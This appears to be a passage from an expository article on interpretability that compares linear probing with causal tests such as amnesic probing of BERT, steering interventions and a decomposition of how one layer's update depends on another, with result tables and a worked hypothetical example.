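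| Concept Allocation Zone velocity | A separation that stays level, whatever information lies behind it |
| Layer ReSAE | Everything an affine map can predict from the same token at the previous selected layer |

The belief point and the velocity compare only how much information layers hold about a concept. If a layer replaced one clue to the concept with another of equal strength, both would show no change, but conditional probing on the previous layer could show a gain.

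### Removing a property from the activation

All of this concerns what a probe can read, not what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes detect. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, then projected the activations to remove the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had the model predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

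The table shows results for BERT's last layer with all the words visible. Without any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
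| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Probes read phrase boundaries well at this layer, but removing that information did no harm, so readable information can go unused. We can conclude much less from the last row, because activations in this version of BERT have 768 dimensions. Removing 738 of them leaves almost nothing, and random removal was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but with six properties they could have detected only a very strong one.

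They also gave the model back the removed label and retrained its final step. This restored word prediction for part of speech, which suggests that the loss came mainly from removing that property. The test doesn't rule out side effects on correlated properties, which also complicate the removal of spurious correlations, because a model that has the label again can partly make up for other losses.

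### The layers where removal hurts

Elazar and colleagues then removed each property at one layer at a time and let the rest of BERT run. When BERT filled in a hidden word, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only toward the last layers. When the word was visible, probes could read part of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did by far the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 41 percentage points.

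Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech in the early layers. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, removing a property at layer 11 also removes whatever the embedding supplied and the stream carried forward. The experiment therefore shows that the output depends on information passing through layer 11, but an earlier layer could have computed that information. Elazar and colleagues go too far when they take the result to show "which layers are actually responsible for processing properties". The two studies also used versions of BERT with different numbers of layers.

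The result is also harder to interpret because later layers can presumably rebuild a removed property from other tokens, or from nonlinear traces that the linear removal missed. With the words visible, removing the property at any of the first seven layers lowered probe scores at later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it in the second half of the network lowered them by 17 to 46 points. Layer 11 may stand out partly because only one layer remains after it to rebuild the property.

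Interventions can also fail because they come too late in the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) changed concepts in Llama 3.1 8B by adding vectors to its activations. Its success score was 0.56 with vectors added at every layer, 0.40 at layers 1 to 10 only, 0.04 at layers 12 to 21, and 0.002 at layers 21 to 30. The paper suggests that the information had moved elsewhere before the later interventions. This can't happen in the same way in BERT, because BERT predicts a word from that word's own activation at the last layer.

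Other experiments confirm that good probe scores don't show where changing a direction will affect the model's output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models trained on both text and images. Probes were essentially perfect at every layer of both. Changing a single direction at layer 5 of Chameleon had a selective effect of 33 percentage points, but a similar change in BAGEL had no effect distinguishable from chance. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It splits the effect of a small change along a direction into three factors. One of them, capacity, closely predicted how much the model's output would shift, and a direction could have little capacity even if it was easy to read.

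*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports what looks like a complete separation between what a probe reads and what the model uses to predict the next token. It traced the features that contribute to the probe's score in one graph and those that contribute to the next token in another. Removing the features that appear only in the probe's graph cut the toxicity score in Gemma-2-2B from 103 to 41 without ever changing the most likely next token. Removing those that appear only in the next-token graph changed that token every time and barely affected the score.

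This result depends a lot on how the features were sorted, because the first group contains only features already classified by the tracing as unimportant for the next token. Removing the features that appear in both graphs lowered the toxicity score even further, to 37, and changed the token on 38% of prompts. The model's response to toxicity and its choice of words therefore overlap considerably.

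The causal evidence for Henry's zones has a similar weakness. Removing the direction between two averages necessarily reduces the distance between them at that layer, so only the part of the effect that persists to the final layer is informative. In the one behavioural test he cites, removing the direction at a zone's peak had no more effect than removing it at a matched control layer.

### How a later layer depends on an earlier one

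Removal experiments ask whether the output depends on a property at a layer. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, ask whether one layer's computation depends on another's. Let $g_i(h)$ be everything that layer $i$ adds to an incoming activation $h$, and let layer $j$ come next. They split what layer $j$ adds into two parts:

$$g_j(h + g_i(h)) = g_j(h) + \delta_{ij}(h)$$

The first part, $g_j(h)$, is the update that layer $j$ would make if the network skipped layer $i$. The second, $\delta_{ij}(h)$, appears only when both layers are present. Suppose the incoming activation contains concept P, layer $i$ adds Q, and layer $j$ adds a signal only when both concepts are present. Without layer $i$ there is no Q, so layer $j$ adds nothing, and the whole signal is therefore part of $\delta_{ij}(h)$.

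Kim and Lim divide the length of $\delta_{ij}$ by the length of layer $j$'s actual update. For neighbouring layers in Pythia-1.4B, this ratio averaged 0.35 before training and 0.58 at the last checkpoint they measured. Because $\delta_{ij}$ and the rest of the update can point in partly opposite directions, the ratio can exceed 1 and isn't a share of the update. The value before training shows that the architecture alone produces some dependence. One likely source is the rescaling at the start of each layer, because whatever layer $i$ writes changes the length of the vector and so the scale of everything layer $j$ reads.

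They extended the split to groups of up to six neighbouring layers, where it isolates the part that appears only when all the layers in the group are present. To test whether the model uses this joint part, they subtracted it from the stream and compared the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length. The joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and group size. This is a fairly weak test, since most random directions probably have little effect on the model. Subtracting an equally long piece of the independent part, $g_j(h)$, would be a harder comparison.

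Dependence between layers and novelty can each occur without the other. If layer $j$ always doubles whatever layer $i$ wrote, $\delta_{ij}$ is large, but an affine map from the activation after layer $i$ predicts the result exactly and leaves no remainder. Now suppose P and Q are both present before layer $i$, layer $i$ works on something unrelated, and layer $j$ combines P and Q. Layer $j$ would do the same without layer $i$, so $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, but the combination is new and part of it stays in the remainder.

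Kim and Lim measure whole updates, so their results don't assign any concept to a layer. Measuring $\delta_{ij}$ only along a chosen feature's direction would get closer to doing that, by showing how much of the signal that layer $j$ writes for that concept depends on layer $i$ having run.

### Several correct layers for one concept

These disagreements don't require any of the methods to fail. Suppose a network computes a concept from context at layer 5, in a form that no affine map of earlier activations can predict, and writes it into one token's activation with strength 1. Layer 9 triples the strength. At layer 14, attention copies the concept to the last token, which determines the output, and the model never consults the original token again. An experimenter who measures the activation after each layer would get these answers:

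| Measurement | Layer |
|---|---|
| First layer where a probe can read the concept at the original token | 5 |
| Gain over all earlier layers at the original token | 5 |
| Steepest rise in probe score at the original token | 9 |
| Layers where removal at the original token changes the output | 5 to 13 |
| First layer where the concept is new at the last token | 14 |

A probe would still detect the concept at the original token up to the last layer, long after the model had stopped using it there. If the researcher probed only layers 12 and 20, both probes would succeed without showing where the concept came from.

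A successful probe is enough if the goal is only to monitor a model. A conditional gain or a remainder supports the claim that the information is new relative to the baseline. A removal that does more damage than suitable controls shows that the model relies on the information at or after that point. None of these results alone supports the claim that the model computes the concept at layer 12. A researcher would also want to show that the concept is new there even relative to the other tokens, and that removing what layer 12 itself writes leaves later layers without it.

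The claim most relevant to remainders is that the model uses the new part of a concept. Removing the whole concept can't test this, because it removes the inherited part too. A researcher could instead replace only the activation's component along the concept's direction with its affine prediction from an earlier layer. In the example, doing this at layer 9 with a prediction from layer 8 would change nothing, even though removing the concept there would change the output. Doing it at layer 5 with a prediction from layer 4 would remove nearly all of the concept, leaving only the average value the prediction supplies.
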